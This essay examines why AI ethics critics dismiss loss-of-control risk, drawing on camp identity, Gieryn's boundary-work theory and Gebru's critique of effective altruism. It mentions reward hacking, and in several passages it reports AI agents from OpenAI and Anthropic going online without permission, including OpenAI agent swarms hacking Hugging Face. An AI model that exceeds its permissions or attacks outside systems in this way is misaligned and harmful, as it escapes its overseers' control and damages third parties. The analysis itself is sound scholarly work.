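# Camp identity and boundary-work as explanations of which AI risks critics reject

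## The dispute and the question it raises

The fields of AI ethics and AI safety both study how artificial intelligence affects society and how to keep those effects good. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, labour, power and the harms of systems already in use. AI safety covers how to make advanced systems reliable and controllable, including how to prevent catastrophes. Their sharpest disagreement is about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that people can no longer correct or stop. Much of the AI safety field treats this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people in AI ethics dismiss it, often as science fiction, while warning of other dangers that also lie partly in the future. This raises the question of why they reject this risk but not the others. Possible answers range from the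 quality of the evidence to dislike of the people raising the alarm.

### Two communities and a philanthropic movement

AI ethics and AI safety differ mostly in emphasis, according to *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* by Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places his own work mainly on the safety side. He lists bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and the energy that AI systems consume under AI ethics. He describes AI safety as concerned with what happens once AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control. The term "AI safety" has narrowed. It once meant practical matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, before researchers worried about power-seeking AI adopted it, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*.

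The two fields also have different origins. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. It traces AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, which a community motivated by existential risk later took up. AI ethics researchers have their own conference, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), whose acronym is also a nickname for the field. AI safety researchers publish preprints and machine-learning papers, but they make much of their argument on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The two groups meet on social media, where *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the evaluation of AI, reports that debate sometimes ends in public personal confrontation.

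Effective altruism (EA) came to AI safety from outside computer science. The movement uses evidence and argument to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers. It began in the late 2000s with causes such as mosquito nets against malaria. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, a critical history from 2022, lists among the movement's sources Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics, Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity and early research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Many effective altruists later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. On this view, if trillions of people may yet live, preventing the loss of that future outweighs most other good deeds, and an AI takeover is one way it could be lost.

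The longtermist argument attracted funding. According to MIT Technology Review, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had directed $260 million to "potential risks from advanced AI" by 2022. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up another longtermist fund, which vanished when his exchange FTX collapsed that November. Critics can therefore easily connect AI safety with Silicon Valley wealth. Its connection to longtermist philosophy is looser. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public, because an AI that killed everyone would kill people now alive, which is reason enough to object without a theory about distant generations.

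### How deep the hostility runs

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk to a student EA club in November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist on leave at OpenAI, described AI ethics and AI alignment (his term for the safety side) as "two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. He was joking, and was five months into the subject. Häggström opens his essay with the joke and thinks it overstated but truer than one might wish.

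Häggström attributes the dispute mainly to competition for attention. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a shorter statement on extinction risk followed in May. More people then complained that talk of doomsday was drawing attention away from present harms. In the literature, Häggström found that calls for the other side to withdraw from the debate came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected the two sides to accuse each other equally. The safety researchers he talked to almost never objected to AI ethicists' work, only to their insistence that talk of AI safety should stop.

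That asymmetry applies to demands for silence but not to contempt. Bristow and colleagues record AI ethicists' complaints that people on the safety side had dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" and gloated over their own press coverage. They withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check how common such remarks were.

The grievance about attention also rests on the empirical claim that attention to existential risk draws attention away from current harms, and the early evidence suggests otherwise. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, tracked several indicators of interest in AI ethics after the two open letters. As Häggström reads the results, attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had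 first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling AI ethics problems. ChatGPT's release raised interest in all AI topics at about the same time, so the indicators cannot isolate the effect of the letters, but they make it hard to treat the crowding-out as established.

### The puzzle

Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, posted a thread of advice to journalists on Mastodon. She urged them to ask who was losing the right to challenge automated decisions, whose labour companies were exploiting, and how "mass surveillance" was "being extended and normalized". In her next post she told them not to let "existential risk" hype distract them, and suggested that anyone who wanted science fiction read a good book.

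The pattern extends beyond one thread. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) lists mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and the concentration of corporate power among the worries of the AI ethics camp. She says the same camp regards existential risks as hypothetical.

This seems odd, because critics could also call it a forecast to predict a fully realised surveillance state run by AI, or a battlefield on which machines choose most of the targets. Both require the technology to improve and institutions to fail. If being about the future were enough to make a claim science fiction, these would qualify too. But they differ from loss of control in at least two respects. Governments already run early versions of both, so the forecasts extend an existing trend. And in both, a person or an institution does the harm, using AI as the instrument.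 The subtitle of a 2023 essay by Lazar and colleagues, a philosopher and two AI researchers, places the greatest risks in "the people who control" technology. A critic who holds that view has a reason to accept the surveillance forecast and resist the takeover forecast, whatever they think of effective altruists.

### Four things that "rejecting" a risk can mean

A critic who is said to reject loss of control may have done any of four different things. We need to know which one before asking why the critic did it.

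A critic may call existential risk from AI improbable. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dismissed it as "just science fiction" in a public debate in June 2023. This is a claim about the world, so evidence can count against it.

A critic may instead deny that the risk deserves priority. The essay just mentioned, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), allows that the year's advances had perhaps raised the chance of an AI going rogue and wiping out humanity, but disputes that preventing this is among the most urgent problems people face. Conversely, Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who now warns of AI takeover, ranks takeover above bias and discrimination while saying that society must urgently confront those as well. A person can hold either position without denying that the other side's risk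 is real.

The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which accompanies a podcast by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes their book *The AI Con* as an attempt to "reject the framing shared by the AI boosters and AI doomers". Critics who take this view think that enthusiasts and alarmists both overestimate how powerful the technology is, and that debating the odds of an AI takeover already accepts too much of that framing.

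Some people decline to discuss certain AI risks at all. Häggström describes AI ethicists who often begin their talks by declaring science-fiction scenarios out of scope, sometimes mentioning the *Terminator* films. This makes no claim about how probable the scenarios are, but Häggström suspects that speakers began doing it to look level-headed and, through repetition, came to believe the dismissal they had only implied.

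A single statement can combine claims about priority, probability and motive. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told MIT Technology Review that effective altruists wanted to justify spending billions on "the science fiction scenario" while people starve. She was complaining about priorities, but she also implied that the scenario was improbable and that their motives were suspect. This mixing matters for any study of motive, because someone who refuses to prioritise a risk on the grounds that hungry people come first has a moral reason that evidence about AI capabilities would not change. Counting that person as a denier of the risk would make critics look more closed to evidence than they are.

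### Competing explanations

One hypothesis, the association explanation, is that critics reject the risk because of who asserts it or who funds the claim. It relies on camp identity, a person's sense of belonging to one of the two communities and standing apart from the other. If this explanation is right, a critic should judge the same claim more harshly when it comes from an EA-funded institute than from a trusted colleague.

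According to the content explanation, critics reject the risk because of the claim's content and the evidence offered for it. If so, their verdict should change when the evidence changes but not when the speaker does.

Häggström leans toward psychology rather than content to explain why AI ethicists reject the arguments for existential risk. He says they rarely explain why the arguments are wrong, and that their explanations tend to fail when they do. His evidence for this is thin, because the typical example he offers is one panel debate in which he was the opponent. Critics who offer no rebuttal may still have a reason for rejecting the arguments, such as thinking that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts the end of the world. Bristow and colleagues list several objections from the ethics side that, right or wrong, are about content. The objections are that safety researchers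 do not describe how AI would cause extinction, attach probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and draw faulty analogies with nuclear weapons.

A recent case shows how hard it is to tell the two hypotheses apart by anecdote. In 2026 Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. If critics on the left reacted only to a speaker's politics, they should have treated him gently. But Bender and Hanna (2026), in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, mocked the event as part of his "descent into doomerism". This suggests that they objected to the content, but Sanders's guests included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, so they may instead have been reacting to an association they disliked.

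The surveillance forecast offers a slightly better test. William MacAskill, a founder of EA, warns in his longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* of authoritarians who use AI and surveillance to lock in their ideology forever, and in the same passage of AI systems that seek power. Critics share the first fear but scorn the second, so association with EA cannot be enough on its own to make them reject a claim. It might still be enough when a claim has no other backers, whereas critics of surveillance had already reached their view through their own research.

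The choice between association and content is not simple, because dislike of a camp may result from rejecting its claim. A person who first finds the takeover story absurd may come to despise those who spend fortunes on it. Bristow and colleagues describe something close to this. They call the credence each side gives to out-of-control AI arguably a root difference, and they say it contributes to later disputes, including whether people who voice the concern are acting in good faith. If so, people should have judged the claim before they came to dislike the camp.

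Something else may also produce both the dislike and the verdict. Aaronson points to politics, since in his experience AI ethics people are almost all on the left and alignment people are often centrists or libertarians. Johnson points to training, which she offers as one lens among several. Many AI safety researchers, she argues, are functionalists who define a system's capabilities by what it does, so they take benchmark scores to measure something real about it. AI ethics draws on constructivism, which treats knowledge and technology as products of social context. This difference could explain why safety researchers are alarmed by rising scores while AI ethics researchers look to the company that owns the system. If politics or training is the real cause, the link between camp and verdict should weaken or vanish among people who share the same politics and the same training.

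### The factions of September 2026

Most of this literature dates from 2023 and 2024, but the dispute has grown since. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Both companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents had gone online without permission, and in OpenAI's case swarms of them had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined other AI executives in calling for a slowdown.

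McQue's guide, published that month, goes beyond the earlier two camps. Besides the AI ethics camp, she describes "safetyists" such as Hinton, and effective altruists, whom she treats as a separate group because they mostly supply the money. Effective accelerationists and the "tech right" want faster development and little regulation. A populist right around Steve Bannon fears for jobs, children and religion. Another group sees AI as a normal technology and rejects utopian and dystopian stories alike. The labels are rough, since McQue groups Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that AI could wipe out humanity, with the funders. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) sorts much the same people into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle.

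Bender had objected to the two-sided picture three years earlier, for a different reason. She wrote in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023) that speaking of a schism implies the two sides were once a whole, and in her view they never were.

The extra factions matter for the explanations above because AI ethicists are not the only people hostile to EA. The US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. The Standard reports that accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen and his allies oppose what they call a well-financed doomsday "cult", which they accuse of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. AI ethicists have long voiced a similar suspicion about regulation that suits large companies, but the accelerationists oppose them on nearly every question of policy and do not come from the left. In the 2023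 debate, the organisers had already paired Mitchell with Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, against Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Neither left-wing politics nor membership of the AI ethics camp can account for everyone on Mitchell's side of that debate.

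## Boundary-work: how researchers mark claims as outside science

When Mitchell called AI takeover "just science fiction" in that debate, she was calling it improbable and also placing it outside science, among the stories that researchers have no duty to rebut. Sociologists call this rhetoric boundary-work. It could explain how dislike of a camp turns into rejection of a claim, because researchers can discredit an idea by saying that its advocates do not do science. But scientists also use this rhetoric against ideas that deserve it, and AI safety researchers use it too.

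### Gieryn's theory and cases

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) asked how people distinguish science from non-science in practice. Philosophers had looked, without success, for a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if observations could refute it. Many scholars had come to think the search hopeless, yet people still made the distinction every day. Journal editors rejected manuscripts as unscientific, and the US National Science Foundation did not fund psychics, though it funded some physicists.

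Gieryn defined boundary-work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary that marks some other intellectual activity as non-science. The characteristics may concern science's practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or organisation. Science has many traits, some of them in tension, and scientists emphasise whichever ones contrast best with the rival at hand. Their description of science should therefore change when the rival changes.

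John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, is the clearest example of boundary-work. He wanted public money and university places for science, but the Church, which had authority over education and the explanation of nature, stood in the way. Governments still asked it for national days of prayer during outbreaks of cholera and cattle plague, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall supported a proposal to test such claims by directing the country's prayers at one hospital and comparing death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment. He argued against the Church by describing science as useful and empirical, and scientists as willing to abandon any idea that the facts contradict.

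Engineers were a different obstacle, because many Britons believed that self-taught craftsmen had produced the Industrial Revolution without help from science. This belief made it hard to argue that progress required paying scientists. Tyndall described science as practical when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical when he compared it with engineering. He said brewers had learned which conditions made good beer but not why, so they could not explain it when a batch went bad. He added that scientists wanted knowledge while engineers wanted money, and that asking for the practical value of science was like asking for the practical value of the *Iliad*.

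In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and the anatomists who opposed them both claimed to be scientific. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that bumps on the skull reveal how strong each faculty is. The anatomists accused them of letting religious and political ambitions corrupt their judgement, keeping their theories too vague to test, and preferring popular opinion to that of experts. The complaint about testing had substance. George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. When the philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, Combe replied that they did not matter because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists won the dispute, and Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic,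 the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to let him form a section.

Gieryn's last case is about scientists who already had authority and wanted to keep the government from interfering with it. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that American research was helping the Soviet military, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at one engineering conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that universities produce basic knowledge, not instructions for building hardware, and it blamed the leaks on espionage, equipment sales and other channels. But when the panel argued for more support for science, it stressed how much American technology depended on the same basic research.

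Gieryn concluded from these cases that scientists are likely to do boundary-work when they want to expand their authority into territory that others claim, expel rivals by calling them "pseudo" or "amateur", or protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for the consequences of scientific work. He thought that disciplines and specialties within science use the same rhetoric against each other, so the theory can apply to two fields that both study AI. He did not accuse anyone of bad faith, since science is both practical and theoretical and Tyndall could sincerely stress either.

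Gieryn later gave more attention to the contest over what counts as science. In *Boundaries of science*, Gieryn (1997) asked which claims count as scientific and who counts as a scientist, and treated the borders between science, technology and society as messy and disputed. His 1999 book on the subject is subtitled *Credibility on the Line*. In this later account, the parties compete for credibility by offering the public their own maps of where science lies.

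In a typical boundary dispute, two groups want the same thing, such as a university post or a government's attention. One group picks a trait that its rival lacks, or seems to lack, and says it is essential to science. It makes this case to a third party with something to give, as Tyndall did to the public and its politicians and the 1982 panel did to legislators. If the audience agrees, the winner gets the money or the post. It can also stop answering its rival's arguments, because people don't expect scientists to keep answering non-scientists.

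In the AI dispute, the prizes include press coverage, research money and a say in regulation. The audiences are mostly journalists, funders and policymakers, few of whom can judge the technical claims themselves.

### Bender on the word "schism"

In 2023 Bender objected to the word "schism" on the grounds that the two fields had never been a single field. Her objection bears on whose views deserve a hearing. A reporter who thinks AI research split has reason to quote both sides as rival schools of one science, while one who thinks the fields were always separate has to ask whether each has any standing on the question. In Gieryn's terms, Bender's position is closer to Tyndall's view of the Church, as a different enterprise with no authority over the facts, than to the anatomists' expulsion of Combe. She could not expel a group that, in her view, had never belonged.

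Her claim is historical, so evidence can count for or against it, and most of the evidence supports it. Bristow and colleagues trace the two fields to separate origins. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a safety insider (a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute) likewise recalls that the fields were almost entirely separate, even though people used to classify AI ethics as "short-term safety", alongside preventing self-driving car crashes.

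Separate origins do not establish whether loss of control is a real danger. Two fields with nothing in common can study the same object, and either may be right about it. To dismiss the danger, Bender also needs an argument about the technology, which she makes in other work.

### "Science fiction"

A label can summarise an argument or replace one. We can tell which by deleting the label and checking whether the writer's reasons still stand.

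The charge of "science fiction" predates the quarrel between the camps. In May 2014, after the release of the film *Transcendence*, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and a fourth scientist warned in *The Independent* against dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", as a University of Nottingham blog recounts. They anticipated the objection nine years before the pause letter, so anger over that letter may have made the charge more popular but cannot have created it.

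Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the extinction statement of May 2023, opens by calling the rise of a murderous superintelligence a "well-known Hollywood plotline". It argues separately that the topic could distract people from more pressing risks such as mass surveillance and disinformation, though *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides evidence against that. The Hollywood comparison is no reason to disbelieve the risk, since there are also films about surveillance states.

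Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, used a similar image but gave a reason. In a press article that The Living Library reposted, she said that "ghost stories are contagious" and that there was no more evidence for existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950. Her claim about the evidence has become harder to defend, because the break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 are evidence of a kind that nobody had in 1950, though they do not prove that AI could end humanity. The same article quotes Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, calling the alarm "preposterously ridiculous". He builds AI systems and does not belong to the ethics camp, so this sort of dismissal is not limited to one side.

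In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) uses science fiction to explain why people believe in thinking machines. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" in 1920, and Isaac Asimov published his laws of robotics in 1942. Bender argues that technologists who speak earnestly of artificial intelligence draw on their audience's familiarity with such stories. This explains why people hold the belief but doesn't show that it is false, since a belief that came from a film can still be true.

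Bender gives separate reasons for her disbelief. She argues that "AI" does not name a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces or produce text are different systems built for different purposes, and calling them all AI creates the illusion of one thing that can learn anything. She also argues that fluent text misleads people because they have to imagine the mind of whoever produced it to understand it, and they do so even when there is no mind. Joseph Weizenbaum found this out in 1966 with ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Finally, Bender says that high scores on a fixed set of test questions cannot establish that a system reasons, unless somebody has a theory of how it produces the answers.

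These arguments would be the same if she deleted every mention of fiction, so here the label only summarizes them. They are not equally strong. The point about separate systems is weakest for language models, since one model can translate, write software and operate a web browser. ELIZA showed that people see minds where there are none, but loss of control does not require a mind, only a system that acts in ways people cannot stop.

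In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) likened attending a conference on the threats of artificial general intelligence to attending "a church service for someone else's faith". He presents himself as someone who looks at what systems can do and how people use them, surrounded by believers in imagined threats. Tyndall drew almost the same contrast between empirical science and dogmatic religion. But Salvaggio says in his title that the safety debate needs sceptics, and a writer who wanted to put that debate outside science would have no reason to join it.

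### "Hype" and "real harms"

Bender's article bases the word "hype" on a track record. AI researchers promised too much in the 1950s and 1960s, and funders cut them off after official reports in 1966 in the United States and 1973 in Britain found great enthusiasm and poor results. Anyone who knows this history has a reason to discount new promises, especially from people who are selling something. That reason applies less directly to people who warn against the product, unless their warnings depend on the sellers' claims about what it can do.

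*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of both fields' literature, collects examples of open confrontation, which is rare in published papers. One work on the ethics side calls loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns", arguing that AI has to work before it can be dangerous for working too well. This is a good argument wherever systems fail at ordinary tasks. Another work urges policymakers to ignore "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". On its own, this phrase is close to Gieryn's description of an expulsion, because it disqualifies rivals as false experts and addresses an audience with the power to give or withhold support.

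"Real harms" is the least obvious of the three labels because its only insult is the implication that other harms are unreal. "Real" can mean either that a harm is already happening or that there is good evidence for it. The two often coincide, but there can also be good evidence for future harms, such as those from climate change.

Bender has good evidence on surveillance. She cites a survey by Kalluri and colleagues of computer-vision papers and patents from 1990 to 2021, which found that 88% handled data about people. In the 1990s, about as many papers contributed to surveillance patents as contributed only to other kinds. By the 2010s, the number contributing to surveillance patents had grown fivefold, while the number contributing only to other kinds had barely changed. The surveillance forecast extends this trend.

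She also notes that facial recognition can ruin lives both when it is accurate and when it fails. This partly explains why critics accept one forecast and reject another. If surveillance does harm whether or not the technology works, a critic can believe that AI is much less capable than its makers claim and still fear a surveillance state. Loss of control, by contrast, happens only if the technology becomes very capable. A critic with a low opinion of AI will therefore accept the first forecast and reject the second, regardless of which camp proposed them.

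### Who counts as an expert

Audiences often judge whether a claim is scientific by whether a scientist made it. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced the influence of public warnings about AI that prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs issued between 2014 and 2018, from the press to government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos, a sociologist of technology, found few AI experts in the debate and calls the people who issued the warnings "expanding experts", meaning people with undoubted expertise in one field who pronounce on another. This is Gieryn's expansion of authority, with cosmologists and businessmen speaking as experts on a subject that computer scientists might have considered their own.

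Galanos also draws a boundary, between people who know about AI and famous people who do not. The criticism applies to Hawking and Elon Musk, but it applies less well to the 2014 article as a whole, because Russell, one of its four authors, had co-written a standard AI textbook. It does not apply to Hinton, whose research on neural networks made today's systems possible.

In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos discusses Hinton's case. He draws on the social construction of technology, a theory that a technology means different things to different groups until one meaning prevails and the debate ends. Galanos describes groups from "singularitarians" to "job-displacementarians" competing to define AI and its dangers.

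The competition also divided AI researchers. Those who worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, remembered how earlier hype had cost them their funding. They often criticised talk of existential risk, and they belittled neural networks as advanced statistics. Neural-network researchers had themselves avoided the name "AI", partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations. Once their methods succeeded, they went back to using it. Galanos thinks Hinton's return to the name, together with his new role as a commentator on existential risk, helped make neural networks synonymous with AI.

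The theory describes how an idea gains authority, and even true ideas have to gain it. The hole in the ozone layer was real, but scientists still had to persuade governments to treat it as a public danger. Saying that people constructed AI as an existential risk therefore does not imply that they made it up, though it can sound that way.

Researchers can also draw the boundary of science through their choice of databases. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), whose title continues "Let's ask science", announces a paper by Jascha Bareis and colleagues. The team reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature full of bold and often unsubstantiated claims. That is far more work than calling something science fiction, and the finding deserves weight. But the team took its papers from Scopus and Web of Science, two indexes of academic publishing,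 so "science" here means what those indexes contain. Safety researchers make much of their case in preprints and on web forums. The choice of indexes is defensible because peer review exists to filter out bad arguments, but the review assesses only the indexed literature, not every argument for the risk.

### Boundary-work by the safety side

AI safety researchers first had to get their own field accepted as science. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their worries into five engineering tasks. One was to prevent "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another was to keep systems reliable in conditions unlike those of their training.

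The former AISI research director believes that the field adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make work on existential risk respectable, by giving it the same name as everyday engineering problems. This was boundary-work aimed at expansion, and it succeeded well enough that others popularised the name "AI existential safety" to stop "AI safety" from losing its original meaning. Yarin Gal, a fellow research director at AISI, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

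The terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment" have since swapped connotations. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, the same author described "AI alignment" as the term more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is a clear case of boundary-work, because the researcher offered no argument against the "crazy" part and seems only to have wanted some distance from it. Groups outside the ethics camp also have a motive for drawing this line. The author says that the Trump administration and technology interests have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" in order to dismiss it, and that this led some people to rename their work "AI security".

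Safety researchers also draw a boundary to keep ethics out of their field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts by defining an AI safety project as one that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition, but people in the field often treat some research that fits it as marginal, or as not AI safety at all. Hardly anyone states this boundary. It is harder to argue with than open insults are, and it may have more influence on who gets jobs and funding.

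"Non-technical" is a more visible marker. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* describes open attacks on safety research by critics from the ethics camp as "non-technical and dismissive". The adjective may be accurate, since an attack on a field's priorities need not contain any mathematics, but it also ranks people, much as Tyndall ranked scientists above brewers. Whether the ranking is fair depends on the question, because predicting what a neural network will do requires technical knowledge, while judging whether a welfare office should let software decide who gets benefits requires knowledge of welfare offices.

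The label "capability denier" is the reverse of the charge of hype. It is applied to people who doubt that AI systems can do what their makers report, and "denier" suggests that the evidence is settled and that they have a motive for ignoring it. The label would be fair for someone who had seen a system perform a task and still insisted that it could not, but it is unfair to someone who, like Bender, accepts the test score and disputes what it measures.

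### A term that both sides share

Words can also help different groups work together. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea of a boundary object, based on a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley. Amateur collectors and professional scientists there used the same specimens, field notes and maps for different purposes. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise, so they can cooperate without first agreeing on what it means.

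In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) argues that "AI safety" is such an object. He compares two American documents. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety covers harms such as discrimination that arise while a system operates normally, and the remedies include independent audits. In SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, safety means preventing certain models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Yet President Biden's executive order on AI used "safety" to cover civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons.

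The vagueness also has drawbacks. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not existential for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. Wang reads this as a challenge to the summit's focus on human extinction. Harris's question also shows a limit of using the same word for different risks. "Existential" had a fixed meaning for her audience, so they could agree with her about the woman without changing their minds about extinction. Wang welcomes such challenges because they reopen the question of whose safety is at stake, which the people who coined "AI existential safety" wanted closed.

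### What would count against the explanation

The concept of boundary-work describes how people exclude a claim from science, but not whether they are right to do so. Edinburgh's anatomists had a professional interest in excluding the phrenologist George Combe, but phrenology was also false. Gieryn insisted that boundary-work does not show that the people doing it are insincere.

The theory also risks fitting any text. We can call it boundary-work if a critic gives no reasons, and even if she does give reasons, we can say that she selected them to make her rivals look unscientific. The theory predicts nothing unless some texts would count against it.

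In Gieryn's account, Tyndall described science differently depending on his opponent, so a critic's use of the same standards against every opponent would be evidence against boundary-work. Bender's standards are largely consistent. She objects both to the companies that promise superintelligence and to the people who fear it on the grounds that neither has shown the technology to be capable of it. Her standards are less clearly consistent elsewhere in the article, where she wants "severe" testing of claims about what AI can do but endorses comparisons of AI companies to colonial empires, which no test could settle. Her defenders can reply that historical analogies and engineering claims need different kinds of support.

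Concessions also count against the boundary-work explanation, because a writer who wants to put a claim outside science gains little by granting part of it. Lazar and colleagues allowed that the chance of a rogue AI had perhaps risen and disputed only the priority given to that risk. Direct engagement with an opponent's reasoning counts against the explanation too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* quotes a safety-side paper's reply to the claim that language models cannot hold beliefs. The reply, that the arguments for this claim "rest on a mistake", treats the other side as people who can be wrong about a shared question.

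The argument that concern about loss of control is premature could provide the best test for boundary-work, because it includes a condition under which it would fail. It depended on AI not yet working well enough to pose that danger, and OpenAI's agents have since hacked an outside company. A critic who accepted the argument on its merits should now either take the concern more seriously or explain why the hack does not show the relevant capability. Continuing to call the concern premature without a new reason would probably be boundary-work.

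## Judging a risk claim by who funds it

Critics also dismiss warnings about loss of control by pointing to the effective altruist money behind them. Timnit Gebru has made the best-known case that this money matters. She co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020. According to TIME, she lost that job after refusing to take her name off a paper about biases in large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Her argument gives good reasons to think that donors steer AI research, but much weaker reasons to think the warnings are false.

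### Gebru's case against effective altruism

Soon after FTX collapsed, Gebru (2022) wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that she had watched effective altruism gain "alarming levels of influence" during two decades in Silicon Valley. She described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male. She argued that its ideology now drove the AI research agenda and had created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

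Gebru gave her account of this history in a 2023 conversation with Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Truthdig published the transcript as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In this account, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel invested in DeepMind, whose stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. After Google bought DeepMind, alarmed backers set up OpenAI. People who thought OpenAI had moved too far from effective altruism then left to found Anthropic, which took hundreds of millions of dollars from donors in that movement, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried. Gebru said that ten years earlier her colleagues had laughed at people with these ideas and she could avoid them, but that by 2023 researchers had to accept the ideas to get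 funding, or at least deal with them.

Gebru next argues that billionaires like longtermism because it presents their money and intellect as necessary for humanity's survival, without requiring them to give up their wealth or compensate the people they exploit. Her example is Musk, who faced a large racial-discrimination case over the treatment of his workers and could regard it as minor compared with the far future.

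Gebru's last premise is that the race hurts people now. Companies take artists' work without consent, and they pay workers to filter disturbing output. One Kenyan worker who did this for ChatGPT said five months of it had left him in a mental state that made him lose his family. Gebru thinks talk of an all-powerful future system hides these harms and also advertises the product, since people who believe OpenAI has built something superintelligent will want to use it.

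### The TESCREAL paper

In 2024 Gebru and Torres extended the argument from effective altruism to seven ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, and Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect a self-improving AI to overtake humanity suddenly. Modern Cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, a community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to reason better. The last two ideologies are effective altruism and longtermism. Torres told Truthdig that the acronym began as a convenience, because even introducing Nick Bostrom meant listing nearly all of these movements.

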